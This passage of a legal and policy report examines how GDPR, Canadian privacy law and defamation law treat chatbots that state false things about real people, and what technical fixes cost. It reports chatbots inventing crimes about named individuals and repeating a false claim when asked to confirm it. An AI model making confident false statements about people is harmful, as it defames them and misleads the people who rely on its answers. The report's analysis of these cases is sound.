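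Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but inaccuracy is assessed with "regard to the purposes for which they are processed". noyb emphasises the accuracy requirement, while the ICO emphasises the purpose of the processing.

noyb stresses the duty to correct. In a complaint about a wrong date of birth, it argued that OpenAI had to erase or correct the error without delay once the person had reported it. The error need not have caused any damage for this argument to work.

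For the ICO, how accurate a system must be depends on what it is used for. Slaughter and May's *Am I hallucinating?* explains that the ICO's provisional 2024 guidance distinguished the legal accuracy principle from statistical accuracy, the share of a system's outputs that are correct. A system can be lawful without always being right, but accuracy is central if people use it to make decisions about others. The law firm observes that a wrong date of birth matters far more in pricing life insurance than in a school quiz.

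This is difficult to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because users have different purposes, which the company often doesn't know. One user may ask about Bernklau out of curiosity, and another may be a landlord he wants to rent a flat from. The ICO advises developers in this position to tell users how accurate the system is. But that leaves the risk with the person described in the answer, who can't control what the reader does with it.

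Christakis thinks the traditional accuracy rule may be neither feasible nor appropriate for language models, because they don't keep records about people as a database does. He considers it excessive to demand absolute accuracy, or to fine a company when a chatbot harmlessly guesses a celebrity's birthday wrong. He wants companies to focus on outputs and do more to avoid confident false statements about individuals. His objection to strict rules is much weaker for an invented murder conviction than for a wrong birthday, so he and noyb may not disagree much about a case like Holmen's.

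A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), states that outputs should comply with the accuracy principle when a model is expected to produce personal data. Developers should therefore consider the final result of training as well as the quality of the text they collect. They should minimise the risk of incorrect output, but the draft does not require them to eliminate it.

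### Can a disclaimer be enough?

Chatbots commonly carry a warning that they can make mistakes. Christakis calls these warnings "explainers" rather than disclaimers because they explain how the system works. In Holmen's case, noyb argued that a small disclaimer clearly isn't enough.

A warning can help establish a tool's purpose. If a company offers a tool only for writing fiction and says so prominently, few users will take its stories as information about real people. But a company that offers a chatbot for looking things up can't plausibly make it a storytelling tool by adding a line of small print. In its privacy policy, which Christakis quotes, OpenAI tells users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output, yet people often ask ChatGPT factual questions, and OpenAI has added web search to help answer them.

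The warning also leaves the false statement unchanged, and in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, a warning only slightly reduced belief in subtle falsehoods. Before anyone reports an error, a warning could reasonably count as one of the steps Article 5 requires. After a report, it seems unlikely to be enough, because Article 16 entitles the person to have the statement corrected, which a general warning does not do.

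### What can someone demand from the company?

Articles 15 to 17 allow people to see their data, correct it and, in some cases, have it erased. Companies normally have a month to respond. These rights are easiest to apply to a database, where an employee can search for a name and change or delete the record.

**Access.** Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to information about where it came from, what the company uses it for and who receives it. A company can provide someone's account details and past conversations, but the model's weights contain no entry under their name to copy. It could search the training text instead, though it might not know which Anna Berg a page describes. The EDPB notes that under Article 11, a company that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect more information just to answer such requests. The person can supply details that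 identify them, but this gives the company more personal data.

The company could also ask the model about her and send her the answers, but these would be only a sample of what the model might write. If 1% of answers contain an accusation that she committed a crime, the company would need 299 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The rate might also change if the question were worded differently.

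Article 16 covers rectification, the correction of inaccurate data. OpenAI told the person in the birthday case that it could stop the wrong date from appearing only by blocking all information about them. It argued that such a block would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed, because the person was a public figure. According to the policy that Christakis quotes, people can ask for a correction, but OpenAI may not be able to make one in every case. Where it can't, they can ask it to remove their data from ChatGPT's output.

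The right to correction suits some false claims better than others. The claim that Brian Hood took part in bribery can be replaced with the fact that he exposed it. In Holmen's case there was no murder, so there is no true version to substitute, and correcting the claim is nearly the same as erasing it. Blocking Bernklau's name removed the accusations against him but also kept users from finding his journalism.

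**Erasure.** Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data deleted on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. The EDPB concedes that, with current technology, a company can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. An output filter can stop an answer from reaching users, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If Hamburg is right that weights contain no personal data, there is nothing further to erase, but otherwise the data remains in the model despite the filter.

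Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the board's candour about this limit but objects that the board's requirements don't always reflect it. For sensitive data such as health records or political opinions, the board's draft asks companies to filter outputs now and to consider machine unlearning in the longer term. But the board accepts that unlearning could replace filters if it ever guarantees deletion.

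Removing the true details from the weights might not help Holmen either. A model with no information about his home town might guess one, and it could still produce the accusation.

### Are language models illegal in the EU?

If companies can't guarantee accurate answers or reliably delete data from their models, it may seem to follow that they can't lawfully offer them. Barczentewicz, in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, attributes this view to some privacy activists and sets out the argument in steps:

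1. Users can get language models to produce false outputs about identifiable people.
2. At least some of these outputs breach the GDPR's accuracy principle.
3. A company could offer a model lawfully in the EU only by making such outputs technically impossible.
4. Nobody can do that at present.
5. Language models are therefore illegal under the GDPR.

Barczentewicz accepts that models can produce false outputs about people, but notes that not every such output reveals data held in the model. Users may have typed the information, or the model may have inferred it from statistical patterns, for example that someone called John Smith is a man. Barczentewicz also accepts that some false outputs could breach the GDPR, but in his view only if the company failed to take proportionate steps within its powers to reduce the risk.

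That leaves the third premise with little support. If a breach consists of failing to take proportionate steps, a company can comply without making errors impossible. Article 5 partly supports this reading because it refers to "every reasonable step", but it also states without qualification that personal data must be accurate. Taken literally, the third premise would also prohibit newspapers, credit agencies and any other service that sometimes gets a fact about someone wrong.

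His other main argument is an analogy with search engines. The Court of Justice considered their value to the public and what their operators were able to do, rather than applying data protection law in its strictest form. People can ask an operator to remove results from searches for their name, but the operator usually keeps the page in its index. Barczentewicz argues that courts should be similarly flexible with language models, which people already use to find information and which are likely to become more accurate. He compares them to search engines in the late 1990s, when strict rules might have prevented later benefits.

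The analogy is weaker for invented claims. A search engine links to pages that other people wrote, and its operator can remove a particular link. The chatbot itself produced the story about Holmen, and its next answer may contain a different accusation. In its draft, the EDPB applies the court's reasoning in the search-engine case to sensitive data that a company collects by accident while scraping the web, but only if the company takes measures to keep that data out of its outputs. It warns against treating the ruling as a general exemption.

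If chatbots are described as tools for finding information, they seem more valuable to society, which supports flexible rules, but their false statements also seem more harmful, because people rely on them. Barczentewicz considers treating chatbots mainly as creative tools instead. Their outputs might then not be subject to the accuracy rule, but he acknowledges that tighter restrictions could be easier to justify.

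Rejecting the argument for a general ban does not rule out narrower claims. Even if the technology is lawful, a company may be in breach if it keeps producing an accusation after someone has reported it, or if it could easily have made its chatbot decline questions about private individuals and chose not to. Separately, authorities can fine a developer or require deletion if it processed personal data unlawfully during development and continues to do so when people use the model, according to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*.

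### Has the EU changed the definition?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the amendment, data would not necessarily count as personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The proposal followed a Court of Justice ruling on pseudonymised data, such as records with codes in place of names. According to the National Law Review, such data may fall outside the definition for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people it describes.

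The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the amendment. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they said a definition should state what personal data is rather than what it is not.

The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and kept the existing definition. They would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A working paper from the Council of the EU describes a new Article 29a that would include the test of "means reasonably likely to be used", currently in an explanatory recital, in the regulation's main text. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so negotiations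 on the final text could not start and the definition in Article 4(1) remained in force.

Even the Commission's version would probably have made little difference to the answer about Holmen, because anyone who reads his full name can identify him. It could have mattered more for training data and weights, since a developer might have argued that it could not realistically tell whom they were about. The member states' position could also affect people who ask a company what its chatbot writes about them, because it would simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests.

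## What have regulators and courts done?

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. Besides citing the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. It added that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, and that OpenAI was therefore processing inaccurate personal data.

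On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. One required OpenAI to correct false information about people who asked, including those who had never used ChatGPT, or erase it if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). According to Christakis's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. It also created a procedure for erasing inaccurate information, but maintained that it could not correct such information.

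Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations. The Polish investigation followed a complaint by security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented details of his life. The EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate this work, and the taskforce published its preliminary views in May 2024. It expected users to take ChatGPT's answers about individuals as fact, whether or not they were accurate. The taskforce considered warnings about errors helpful but not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. This view supports noyb's position on disclaimers, but the taskforce's views are not binding.

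### The complaints that went to Ireland

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across Europe deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. Since then the DPC has led cross-border cases against the company.

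noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT in Austria on 29 April 2024, on behalf of a public figure. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that the chatbot repeatedly got his birthday wrong instead of admitting that it did not have the date. noyb asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop-shop, but in September 2024 the authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC in January 2025. It was still pending there late that year.

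noyb addressed the complaint about Holmen to OpenAI's American company instead of its Irish subsidiary. This did not keep the case in Norway, and by 30 June 2025 the DPC had become the lead authority. The log that noyb keeps has no later entry and still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after the complaint.

The Data Protection Commission has closed at least one complaint about ChatGPT without ruling on it. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch user who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. The user was dissatisfied with the reply and complained in October. A year later, OpenAI sent the user a copy of the data it held and some information about training. When the user objected that this was not enough, OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. It had searched for the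 user's email address and found nothing, but acknowledged that such a search would miss other mentions of the person.

The DPC then asked the user to get in touch if this was unsatisfactory. When the user didn't reply, the DPC treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed the case in May 2025, 19 months after it began. Holmen's case could end the same way only if he and noyb accepted OpenAI's offer or stopped responding. There would then be no ruling on whether an invented murder conviction breaches the accuracy principle.

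Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) published work on AI takes place outside formal cases. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss new products with DPC staff before launching them in Europe, and reports a large increase in such discussions about AI between 2021 and 2025. The report's observations on AI have separate headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. On 4 December 2026, the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced further talks with technology companies about AI agents and model training. The DPC does not appear to have published any decision on false answers about people.

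### Why a court annulled Italy's fine

The Garante continued its own investigation after it let ChatGPT return. In December 2024 it announced that OpenAI had to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Garante Privacy, 2024). It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak, had not identified a legal basis for training its models, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had no system for checking ages. It also penalised OpenAI for not running an information campaign that the regulator had ordered in 2023.

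The fine did not include a penalty for breaching the accuracy principle. Even if OpenAI had paid it, the decision would not have settled what a company owes someone its chatbot has falsely accused.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, accepted the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. It annulled the Garante's entire decision without considering the other nine grounds.

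The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company sets up its first European establishment during an investigation, so the court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. According to that opinion, the new lead authority takes over any pending case, and competence can change until there is a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide to applying the GDPR consistently across Europe.

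The Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings in January 2024. The DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment the following month, but the Garante did not adopt its decision until 2 November. In the court's view, the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland in February.

The Garante had tried to divide the case, sending Ireland the part about ongoing conduct and keeping the breaches it considered finished before February 2024. It pointed out that the EDPB's opinion was "mainly" about continuing breaches, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It is often unclear whether a breach has ended, and a court would have to examine the alleged breach in detail before deciding which authority could investigate it.

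The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of a breach should apply. The court answered that the GDPR had applied throughout and that only the facts had changed, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland. The GDPR lets a national authority act in purely local cases, in emergencies, or when the lead authority declines a case, but the court found that none of these exceptions applied. It also noted that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

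Lawyers disagree about whether any regulator can still pursue the alleged breaches. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take them up, so that the case "merely changes hands" (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga think that nobody may now be able to (*Establish, Then Escape?*, 2026). A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If the court is right that Italy lost its power over that period, and Ireland never had any, neither country's authority can act on OpenAI's conduct during it.

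Christakis and Monga illustrate the risk with DeepSeek, a Chinese company without an EU establishment that a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an Irish office a month before one of them issued a fine, then under the Rome court's reasoning that fine would be invalid and all the other investigations would end. But it is doubtful that Ireland could punish conduct in other countries that had ended before the office opened. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

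Delay is a problem for Holmen, but his complaint should not fall into this gap. ChatGPT accused him in August 2024, six months after the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment, so the DPC can hardly argue that the answer came too early.

The Garante could still appeal the judgment to a higher court, but Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case ends with the annulment.

### Can regulators change products without fines?

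Christakis argues that formal enforcement has almost disappeared in this field. When he wrote in March 2026, the Garante was the only European authority that had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, and a court had just annulled it. He finds the Garante's main criticisms hard to dispute, although he had questioned the size of its fine, which was not far below the €20 million Clearview AI was fined for mass collection of biometric data. He also wonders whether a political fear of harming innovation has made authorities more cautious.

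His claim is strongest if limited to the launch of ChatGPT. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports a later fine of €158,000 for another companion chatbot. The Garante also restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data at the start of 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026). But none of these cases appears to be about invented accusations.

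GDPR cases also rarely end in fines. Only 1.3% did between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land (2026). A small number of fines for AI companies therefore doesn't show that regulators treat them more leniently than other companies.

Christakis gives several examples of regulators getting companies to change products without a final decision. Italy's ban is the most convincing, because the Garante set specific conditions and OpenAI made changes within weeks. In June 2024 pressure from the DPC led Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta waited almost a year, then started with clearer notices, an easier way to object and new output filters. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' posts. X agreed to end the practice permanently, but only after the DPC had gone to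 court, so this case was hardly informal.

Regulators' influence on slower changes is harder to judge. Christakis believes OpenAI and its competitors would not have set up European offices or published European privacy policies voluntarily, but a company that sells to millions of Europeans also has commercial reasons to do so.

Most of his examples concern training data, users' choices and age checks. Regulatory pressure has helped individuals less when they discover a false accusation. After a Bavarian official intervened for Bernklau, the accusations disappeared for only three days. An informal agreement also leaves the company's legal duties unclear, so the next person affected has no ruling to rely on. A formal decision on Holmen's complaint could establish whether OpenAI can simply block an answer or must also change the model.

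### Canada's joint investigation

The most detailed official examination of ChatGPT's accuracy about people comes from Canada. The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy authorities began a joint investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2023 and published their findings on 6 May 2026. They questioned OpenAI's employees and tested ChatGPT themselves between November 2023 and May 2024.

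The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that it asked OpenAI for any analysis of how accurate ChatGPT's answers about individuals were. OpenAI referred it to an outside study that gave ChatGPT a hallucination rate of 3%. But that study measured how well chatbots summarised a document they were given, which is much easier than answering a question about a person without one. After further questions, OpenAI confirmed that it had no general assessment of its own.

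OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on nine other categories of question, such as history, science and business. The regulators calculated from those results that between 20% and 50% of answers were inaccurate, depending on the model and the subject. OpenAI objected that the tests did not represent overall accuracy and had not been designed to assess personal information. The regulators had no better figures because OpenAI had not produced any. OpenAI has since published test results for newer models, including results on the PersonQA test.

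Under federal law, personal information must be as accurate as its purpose requires, so the regulators did not demand perfect accuracy. They accepted that a wedding speech needs less accuracy than an assessment of a job or housing application. OpenAI described its purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next word, but its rules also allowed people to use ChatGPT for biographies and, with human review, to help with employment decisions. The regulators concluded that users needed enough information to judge whether an answer was accurate enough for their purpose.

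They found ChatGPT's warning inadequate for this. The warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", appeared in small grey letters at the bottom of the page, below the box for typing questions and away from the answer. Answers only sometimes included their own warnings, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a reader could use to check a claim about someone.

The regulators warned that ChatGPT's authoritative tone, as well as its mixing of true and false details, encourages people to rely on it too much. In one of their tests, ChatGPT falsely stated that an academic had taken part in a research project, and it repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. The regulators did not measure how readers react to such answers, so their warning is a judgement about risk.

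### Four laws and different results

All four authorities examined the same product, but their laws differ on when personal information has to be accurate.

| Law | When accuracy is required | Finding on accuracy | Result of the whole investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal | Always, as far as the purpose makes necessary | Breach | Conditionally resolved |
| Alberta | Whenever an organisation collects, uses or discloses the information, as far as is reasonable | Breach | Unresolved |
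| British Columbia | When the organisation is likely to use it for a decision about the person, or disclose it to another organisation | Breach where either of these happened | Unresolved |
| Quebec | When the organisation uses it for a decision about the person | No finding | Partly resolved, with conditions |

Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells someone in Vancouver that Anna Berg is a thief. If that person is an employer, the answer could breach British Columbia's accuracy rule, because OpenAI has disclosed the claim to another organisation, but the rule may not apply if the person is a curious neighbour. In Quebec, even the answer to the employer might not be a breach, because the authority there looked for evidence that ChatGPT itself had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people and found none.

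The authorities reached different overall results, however, mainly because of consent. OpenAI trained its models on text from public websites without asking the people it described. The federal commissioner interpreted his law flexibly, weighing privacy against businesses' need to use information, and accepted OpenAI's new safeguards. The authorities in Alberta and British Columbia concluded that their laws are more specific and did not allow them to do the same. In their view, OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. Quebec's authority also left consent unresolved, as well as how long OpenAI keeps data.

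"Well-founded and conditionally resolved" means that the commissioner found breaches of the law but is satisfied with OpenAI's changes and promises, provided the company carries them out. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but agreed to send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met every commitment. The last deadlines were on 6 November 2026, six months after publication. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* adds that OpenAI has retired the models it trained in breach of Canadian law.

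On accuracy, OpenAI promised less than the regulators had first recommended. The regulators had asked for an assessment of how accurate ChatGPT's answers about individuals are, a more prominent warning that included the result, and links to sources for personal information. They also wanted ChatGPT to highlight any claim that had no source. This could have helped someone reading about Holmen tell the false murder claims from any true details that had a source. Instead, the federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's newer accuracy tests, its optional web search and a promise to link to an article called "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" from a blog post for Canadians. The regulators considered OpenAI's new measures but did not assess its newer models, so the federal result relies heavily on the company's own account of how well those measures work.

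### Access, correction and deletion in Canada

The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct or remove their information. Users could download their account data, but some of the files were hard to open or understand without technical skills. To find out what the training data contained about them, people had to supply a unique identifier, such as an email address or phone number. If OpenAI could not connect the information to one person, it would disclose only whether the name appeared.

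When someone reported a false answer, OpenAI first checked whether the information related to that person and whether the model had produced it. It could then try to correct the model through further training. If that was impossible, it added the person's name or other verified information to a blocklist, which kept ChatGPT from answering questions about it. The regulators accepted that blocking might sometimes be the only workable fix. But if OpenAI could not verify who the information was about, it did not correct or block the information, and it could not tell the regulators how often this happened.

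People with common names are the most likely to fail this check. The true details in a mixed answer might help them, since an accusation that includes Anna Berg's town and running club is easier to connect to the right woman. However, the only examples of identifiers OpenAI gave the regulators were email addresses and phone numbers.

Canadian privacy law has no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw consent to the use of their information. OpenAI said it could not remove one person's data from a trained model, because training spreads the data's influence across the weights without recording where. Instead, OpenAI filters the person's information out of answers and future training data. It may refuse to do this for public figures, which it generally takes to mean people with a Wikipedia page.

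OpenAI has since introduced a way to block a single false detail about a public figure while still allowing ChatGPT to give accurate ones. It can also make ChatGPT search the web when a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. The federal commissioner considered these measures, together with OpenAI's filtering of its training data, adequate for handling such requests.

### Japan, South Korea and Brazil

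Regulators in these countries have focused on how companies collect and protect data. In June 2023 Japan's privacy authority warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without permission and told it to explain in Japanese how it used people's information. The following month South Korea's authority fined the company 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report promptly that the March 2023 leak had affected 687 people in the country. In July 2024 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' posts, then lifted the order about two months later when Meta agreed to give people more information and an easier way to object.

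The South Korean case involved a real leak, but the leak came from ChatGPT's software, not the model's weights. None of the three cases dealt with a chatbot inventing claims about someone.

### What true details can do in a defamation suit

Someone who sues for defamation has to show that the false statement is about them, or "of and concerning" them, as American courts put it. As under the GDPR, true details can identify someone when a name alone does not. If a chatbot called Anna Berg a thief and also gave her town, running club and job, those details would help her show that the statement was about her, even though they are harmless in themselves.

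Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 over an answer from Bing. It combined an accurate description of his career with the conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Readers might have realised that the criminal's biography alone was about another man, but the professional details connected the crime to the educator. No judge ruled on whether the answer was defamatory, because a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024.

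To win a defamation case, a claimant must prove more than that the statement was about them. Mark Walters, the radio host, lost his suit against OpenAI even though ChatGPT had named him. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer. Walters had no part in the case and had never been the treasurer.

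On 19 May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The chat had included warnings about ChatGPT's limits, he had the real complaint, and he soon established that the claim was false. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or acted with "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, which he would not have needed to prove to ask for a correction under the GDPR.

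The ruling depends heavily on Riehl. It would be much harder to apply to MacIsaac, whose hosts believed the false summary. He withdrew his suit before any court could decide whether it applied.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck got more from AI companies than Walters did. In April 2025 he sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He was at home in Tennessee that day. Meta settled in August and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no precedent for other plaintiffs.

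His suit against Google, filed that October, could still produce one. The court's refusal to dismiss it does not establish that Google defamed him, and there appears to be no verdict yet.

In Europe, a claimant can sometimes get a quick court order to stop a false statement without first proving a financial loss. In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI at the request of Campact, a German campaigning organisation. Grok had posted a false claim on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, which relies on donations. The court held xAI responsible because the claim appeared on an account that the company runs.

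Campact is an organisation, so the case did not involve anyone's private details. Grok's answer was also public, whereas Holmen received his answer in a private conversation. To apply the same reasoning to him, a court would have to decide whether a company adopts its chatbot's statement as its own when the chatbot shows it to only one user.

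## Which technical measures help, and what do they cost?

A regulator or court can order a company to stop its chatbot from repeating a false claim, but engineers have to find a way to do it. They can change the training text, the model, the web pages the chatbot retrieves or the answer the user sees. Most of these changes reduce either leaks of private details or false claims, and some make the other problem worse.

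### Masking names before training

OpenAI has developed a tool that masks details identifying private people in web pages, licensed text and users' conversations before a model trains on them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that the tool uses context to tell private people from public figures and fictional characters. For example, it can leave a politician's office phone number in the text but mask her home number. When a page contains someone's opinions, the tool masks the identifiers that connect the opinions to that person.

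OpenAI has also released a small model called Privacy Filter, and says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. The filter labels every token in a passage and masks private names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks the sender's name, email address and phone number in an email about a product launch, but it also masks the launch date, which isn't information about a person.

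OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its internal tool found 98–99% of the personal details in a public benchmark, with a false positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI had fine-tuned the tool on a small part of the same benchmark and did not let the regulators examine its systems. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the public version without fine-tuning on 32 datasets in 14 languages. The table shows four of the English results.

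| Type of text | Share of personal details it found | Share of its detections that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial text written to contain personal data | 85% | 86% |
| Customer support | 84% | 46% |
| Artificial medical text | 82% | 32% |
| Financial documents | 49% | 64% |

Uppala counted a detection as correct only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so some errors are near misses. Still, the filter did worst on the details that matter most here. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.40 for names and 0.49 for postal addresses, compared with 0.76 for phone numbers and 0.78 for email addresses. In a separate test of names in news and encyclopaedic text, it scored 0.21 for languages in the Latin alphabet, 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian. Many of those names presumably belong to public figures, whom the filter is designed to ignore, but this doesn't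 explain the gap between alphabets. Uppala did not test Norwegian.

A small miss rate can add up across many pages. Suppose the runner's name appears once on each of 20 pages of race results, and a tool finds and removes 98% of mentions. If its misses are independent, there is a 33% chance that her name remains on at least one page. If the tool finds 84%, the chance is 97%, and her name will remain on about three pages on average.

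A tool that fails to recognise an unusual name once is likely to fail again, so its misses probably aren't independent. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training models on text after a program had removed the names of people, places and organisations. The program missed 10–13% of mentions, and these were more likely to be rare names. This hardly affects the project's aim, because rare names contribute little to a model's general knowledge. But it matters for someone with a rare name, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because the program is more likely to leave that name in the text.

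### Removing duplicate pages

Developers also delete repeated documents, because models memorise repeated text more easily. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) argued for this as a privacy measure. But *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication isn't enough to remove sensitive data such as medical records. Even after OpenAI removed redundant content from GPT-3.5's training data, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from the version of ChatGPT that used the model.

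Deduplication also wouldn't help the runner much. Her 20 pages report different races, so none is a copy of another, and a model can still learn her town from all of them.

### Does a model with fewer facts abstain or invent?

Masking can keep a model from learning a true detail, but what the model writes instead probably depends on whether the masking removes the name or the detail. If a tool masks the runner's name everywhere, the model will have no basis for recognizing it, and the experiments by Anthropic and by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is then more likely to decline to answer. If the tool masks only her town, the model may recognize her name but lack the facts about her, and models tend to invent details in that situation.

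Masking could help or hurt a court reporter. If the tool removed Bernklau's name from all his articles, it would remove the association between his name and other people's crimes. If it kept his bylines but masked his name on a page describing him as a journalist, the association would remain and the model would lose information that could correct it. Nobody seems to have tested this with real reporters.

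Magnussen and Böhme cite research in which language models that were supposed to obscure private information replaced it with plausible inventions. A privacy measure can therefore lead to answers that mix true private details with false claims, or to false training text if a developer trains on the result. Replacing private details with neutral labels such as "private person" avoids this.

OpenAI argues that it should not remove all personal information even if it could, because models have to learn how such information fits into sentences. It also keeps the unmasked originals.

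### Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can reward a model for declining to answer when it is unsure. OpenAI's 2025 article on why models hallucinate compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

For every 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. SimpleQA also consists of questions that earlier models often got wrong. On easier questions, a cautious model could lose more right answers by abstaining. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was wrong more than half of the time.

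A model would have to abstain from individual claims to prevent mixed answers. If asked who the runner is, it could give her club and town and say it has no reliable information about her job. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily than other errors during post-training. This should work best against guesses, but may do less against associations like the one between Bernklau and the crimes he covered, because the internal activity that Cheang and colleagues studied was a poor indicator of such errors.

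### Refusing questions about private people

Companies also train models to withhold private information even when they have it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that in an internal evaluation this training was 98% effective for GPT-3.5 and 100% effective for GPT-4, but gave them nothing to corroborate the figures. The training covered personal identifiers such as home addresses, and OpenAI had no measure of whether the models disclosed opinions or rumours about people. A later version of ChatGPT still gave the journalist Matt Novak his own old phone number in May 2026.

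Refusing to give out addresses doesn't stop a chatbot from making false accusations. Magnussen and Böhme propose a broader rule, training models to refuse any question about someone who isn't famous. If this worked, it would have prevented both the true and the false parts of the answer about Holmen.

This measure would burden people with ordinary reasons to ask, such as a patient who wants to know where a surgeon trained or a reader looking for other work by a local journalist. Developers would also have to decide who counts as famous. A strict rule would make Bernklau's journalism harder to find, but a loose one would leave moderately known people like him exposed to false claims.

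### Looking people up on the web

Web search lowers error rates and gives users links they can check. In one of OpenAI's biography tests, it lowered the error rate from 3.7% to 1.0%. noyb credits web search with ending the false answers about Holmen.

Web search can also expose more private information. The Canadian regulators asked two versions of ChatGPT the same questions and found that GPT-4 with browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it. Because the models also differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to search. But search gives a chatbot access to details that were too rare for the model to memorise, or that a masking tool removed from its training text. Even if a company masked an address in every training document, its chatbot could still read it on a data broker's page.

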